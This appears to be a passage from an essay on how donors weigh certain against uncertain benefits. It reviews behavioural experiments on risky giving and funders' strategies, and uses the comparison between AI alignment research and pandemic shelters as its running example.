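Alignment research also benefits from the appeal of eliminating a danger entirely. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people will pay more to cut a danger from 1% to zero than from 2% to 1%, though each cut removes one percentage point. A programme that might "remove the AI danger completely" therefore sounds better than one that is sure to reduce it by a tenth, even though both have the same expected value in the running example.

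### Risk as an excuse to keep the money

The people who answered these questionnaires did not have to give anything up. When people can keep the money themselves, they have another motive for pointing out that a charity might fail. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) designed an experiment to separate that motive from an ordinary dislike of risk.

She recruited 100 Stanford students and first asked each one how large a donation to the American Red Cross they would value as much as $10 for themselves. Forty-two would not give up the $10 even for a $30 donation, and one gave inconsistent answers. Her main analysis covers the other 57, whose average answer was $17.30. She then offered them choices between sure payments and lotteries, with the money going either to them or to the charity.

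A 5% chance that the charity would get nothing lowered the value the students put on a risky donation by 8% when they compared it with a sure donation, and by 32% when they compared it with money for themselves. But they accepted risk to their own winnings more readily when the alternative was a sure donation to charity. Distrust of the Red Cross can't explain this last result, because the risk was in the student's own payment.

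The economist Marie Claire Villeval and her co-authors found that people use unknown probabilities about as much as known ones as an excuse not to give. A donor who says AI safety is too uncertain to fund, and then keeps the money, therefore has some reason to doubt their motive. So does someone who declines to pay for a shelter because a pandemic may never come.

It applies much less to a donor who has already set the money aside and is only choosing where to send it. There, the students in Exley's study treated the charity's risk almost exactly as they treated their own. Her regression results also imply that, on average across all the comparisons, they valued a 5% chance of a payment at about 15% of the sure payment, three times its expected value. A risk-averse donor with the function r(p) = p², used in the earlier calculations, would value that chance at only 0.25% of the sure payment.

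The 15% may be somewhat too high, because the students chose from lists that rose in steps of 5%, and careless answers near the bottom of a list are more likely to be too high than too low. Most donations to prevent catastrophes also have a far smaller chance of success than 5%. Still, the result suggests that when ordinary people are told the odds, they may give small chances too much weight rather than too little.

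### Giving somebody a chance

In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) studied gifts between strangers. They paired 152 students at the University of Maryland and gave one student in each pair 100 tokens, worth $10, to divide. These students gave away 21 tokens on average when the other person was certain to receive them.

In another version, each token the student gave away raised the other person's chance of winning 100 tokens by one percentage point. The expected value of each token given was the same as before, but the average gift fell to about 15. Most of the fall came from people giving smaller amounts rather than more people giving nothing. Those who gave most in the certain version also tended to give most in the risky one.

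The students may have been using the risk as an excuse, since a person who won nothing couldn't tell whether their partner had been stingy or they had just been unlucky. Brock and colleagues put more weight on fairness. They think people care both about having equal chances and about ending up with equal amounts, and a winner who receives 100 tokens ends up with more than the giver. In *Dictating the Risk*, a published comment on the experiment, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) object that this explanation assumes the givers were indifferent to risk. A giver who thinks a 20% chance of 100 tokens is worth less than 20 tokens might give less for that reason alone.

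In one version of the game, either the student or the other person could win a prize, but not both, and the student decided how to divide the chances. Forty-three per cent of students gave away part of their own chance. They seem to have thought that they were giving the other person something of value, whether or not that person won. A supporter of shelters who says that protection is a benefit even if the pandemic never comes is appealing to the same idea.

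However, the prize draw took place the same day and somebody in each pair could win, whereas most people protected by a shelter would never learn whether it had been worth having. Shelter donors also lack the fairness motive, because they are not competing with the occupants.

### Real charities

*Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* (Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes, 2022) reports the experiment closest to the donor's actual choice. The researchers recruited 1,506 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 1,245 who passed their checks. Each person earned 75 pence and could keep it or give some or all of it to one of two real charities.

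One charity in each pair provided malaria nets, deworming or cash transfers, which have a high chance of working. The other worked against a danger that might never arise, and was either the Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics and other health disasters, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger from AI. About 36% of people gave something, and 85% of those donors chose the charity with the more reliable benefit.

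Later, the researchers showed each person a single charity, picked at random. When the charity was a reliable one, 36% of people gave, compared with 23% when it was working against a catastrophe. Gifts to the catastrophe charities were also smaller. The preference for reliable charities is therefore not just a result of showing the two kinds side by side.

Dislike of risk is a much less certain explanation for donors' choices. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes measured people's attitudes to risk with a game in which opening more boxes earned more money but could lose it all, and their attitudes to unknown probabilities with a version of Ellsberg's urns. Neither measure predicted which charity people chose, and further tests indicated that any effect was very small.

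Donors who gave to a charity working against a catastrophe tended to rate it as having more impact. They gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. But many who picked malaria nets may have thought that nets do more good, which is a judgment about expected value rather than a preference for certainty.

The charities also differ in ways that have nothing to do with probability. Someone might prefer to help poor people or find an AI catastrophe hard to take seriously. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes tried to control for this by removing the charities' names and causes from the descriptions shown to some participants. They also explained expected value to others. Too few people in these groups donated for the results to be informative.

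The experiment can't show whether people prefer pandemic work to AI work, because the researchers put both in the same category. There is a hint in a follow-up survey of 101 people, who rated from 0 to 10 the chance that each charity's work would succeed.

| Charity | Chance of success | How far one can put numbers on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Center for Health Security | 4.3 | 4.7 |
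| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The public rated pandemic work and AI work almost equally reliable, although they thought pandemic work was somewhat easier to quantify. The Center for Health Security doesn't build shelters, and people might rate a physical shelter higher. The survey also predates the AI systems that made the danger familiar to the public. Still, if pandemic protection seems surer to people only when they picture a building, that would fit the pseudocertainty explanation.

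### What large funders say they do

A foundation makes many grants, so it can ask how they perform as a group. People are not good at this without help. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

In one experiment, people chose between a sure gain and a gamble, and between a sure loss and a gamble. Most (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is better because it has the same odds but wins $250 or loses $750. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. A foundation that approves each grant separately, playing safe with some and gambling with others, could end up with a similarly poor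 set of grants.

In 2016, Karnofsky, who became one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, described hits-based giving, in which a funder judges its grants together and accepts that most may fail, provided the few successes are large enough to make up for the rest. Venture capitalists invest in new companies on the same principle. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failure. His examples of past hits included the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries.

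If twenty independent grants each have a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed, so a hits-based funder would not reject the alignment programme because of its odds. But the comparison with venture capital is weaker for work on preventing catastrophes, because an investor can see which companies made money and learn from it. A funder of alignment research can see whether a method passes its tests and whether developers adopt it, but if no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the grant prevented one, and the funder could be wrong about its hits for decades.

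Open Philanthropy also practised "worldview diversification". A worldview is a set of moral and factual beliefs, such as the belief that future generations matter as much as people alive today. The foundation gave substantial sums to the best projects under each worldview it found plausible, instead of spending everything under the most convincing one. It argued that spending on any one cause has diminishing returns, and that staff with experience in several fields could change course more easily. It also argued that splitting the money was fair, because supporters of the different worldviews would have agreed to share it if they had not known which worldview would control it.

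The policy explains how one foundation can fund both malaria nets and AI safety without being averse to risk. It gives little help in choosing between a shelter and alignment research, because people usually defend both under the same worldview, concern for humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications in February 2025 for about $40 million of technical AI safety research. Its review of shelters, mentioned at the start, was more cautious. The size of the purchase may matter too, because a funder can spread $40 million over many research teams and see which do well, while the same sum would cover less than a quarter of the cost of the cheapest "ultimate bunker".

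### One donor's reasoning

Michael Dickens, who publishes his reasons for giving, avoided donating to reduce existential risk for more than ten years. He thought the people who worked on it often ignored animals, and he disliked the way they talked about extinction. In 2024 he decided he had let this distaste override what he believed. He gave mainly to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI.

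Certainty plays almost no part in his choice of cause. He thinks engineered pandemics are much less likely than AI to cause human extinction, partly because he has heard biologists say that it would be very hard for a pandemic to kill everyone, so he would have little interest in a shelter even if it never failed. He also doesn't expect his own choice to succeed. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50% and calls campaigning for a worldwide ban "a bad plan", though less bad than any other he knows.

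He compares a donation to a vote, which matters only if the result would otherwise be a tie. His middle guess in 2024 was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that people would spend only $1 billion on it. On those figures a donation would seem pointless, but he was very unsure of both, which makes a large difference to the donation's value.

Suppose a donor can spend $1 billion on a problem, and the best guess is that solving it would cost $100 billion, with the uncertainty following a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. If the typical error is a factor of ten, there is a 2.3% chance that $1 billion is enough, and doubling the spending raises the chance to 4.5%. If the typical error is only a factor of about three, the chance is 0.003%, or 0.03% with double the spending. The long shot is therefore worth more when the donor knows less, because a wider range of possible costs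 includes more cases where the problem is cheap to solve. An ambiguity-averse donor would treat the same uncertainty as a reason not to give.

Dickens's model favoured AI policy over technical research by about three to one. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs the ratio exceeded a thousand, but research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without government action was close to even. The model is better evidence of how he thinks than of where money does the most good, because he had decided to fund policy work before he built it and said he would have started by changing the model if its results had contradicted his view.

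He does look for reliability in the organisations themselves. He prefers groups that state their concern about AI plainly, because he thinks that a large minority of people in AI safety are making things worse and that he can't judge complicated political strategies. He also rates MIRI higher because he has thought well of it for ten years and expects to continue to. In 2025 he reviewed research on protests and became more confident that peaceful ones help, though the good evidence was about nationwide protests, not small ones like those he had funded. So a donor can accept a small chance of success and still want to be fairly sure that the gift won't backfire.

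### Whether a bias refutes the preference

Someone who favours alignment research might use these experiments to dismiss the case for shelters. If a preference changes when only the wording changes, it can't be a response to what the projects would do. This is why Tversky and Kahneman regard pseudocertainty as a more basic fault than the Allais choices. A person can make the Allais choices and still have a consistent attitude to risk, as Buchak argued, but no theory of rational choice allows the same gamble to be better under one description and worse under another.

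Gaines takes a different view: "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error." A person can reasonably prefer either saving 200 people for certain or taking the gamble. The mistake is to switch between them when only the wording changes. Correcting it means giving up one of the two choices, but the experiment doesn't show which, because being cautious under both descriptions is as consistent as being bold under both.

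Tversky and Kahneman also concede that it is hard to tell whether people overvalue the complete removal of a risk or undervalue a partial reduction. If they undervalue partial reductions, the remedy is to value the alignment programme more highly, without lowering the value that supporters place on the shelter.

The same research also raises doubts about the preference for long shots. According to prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight, and Exley's students did so. If a bias were enough to refute a preference, it would refute the enthusiasm for a 1% chance of saving the world as well as the preference for a sure thing. Supporters of alignment research would reply that they rely on calculations rather than the feeling, but supporters of shelters can give the same reply if they have calculations of their own.

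The impression that the shelter is safer is very weak evidence for choosing it, though many people rely on it, because a change of wording can produce that impression. A preference for the shelter is better supported if it remains after the donor has seen the overall odds, the expected deaths and the expected lives saved. It may then rest on the shelter being easier to test, or on a dislike of unknown probabilities, and other people can examine that reason directly.
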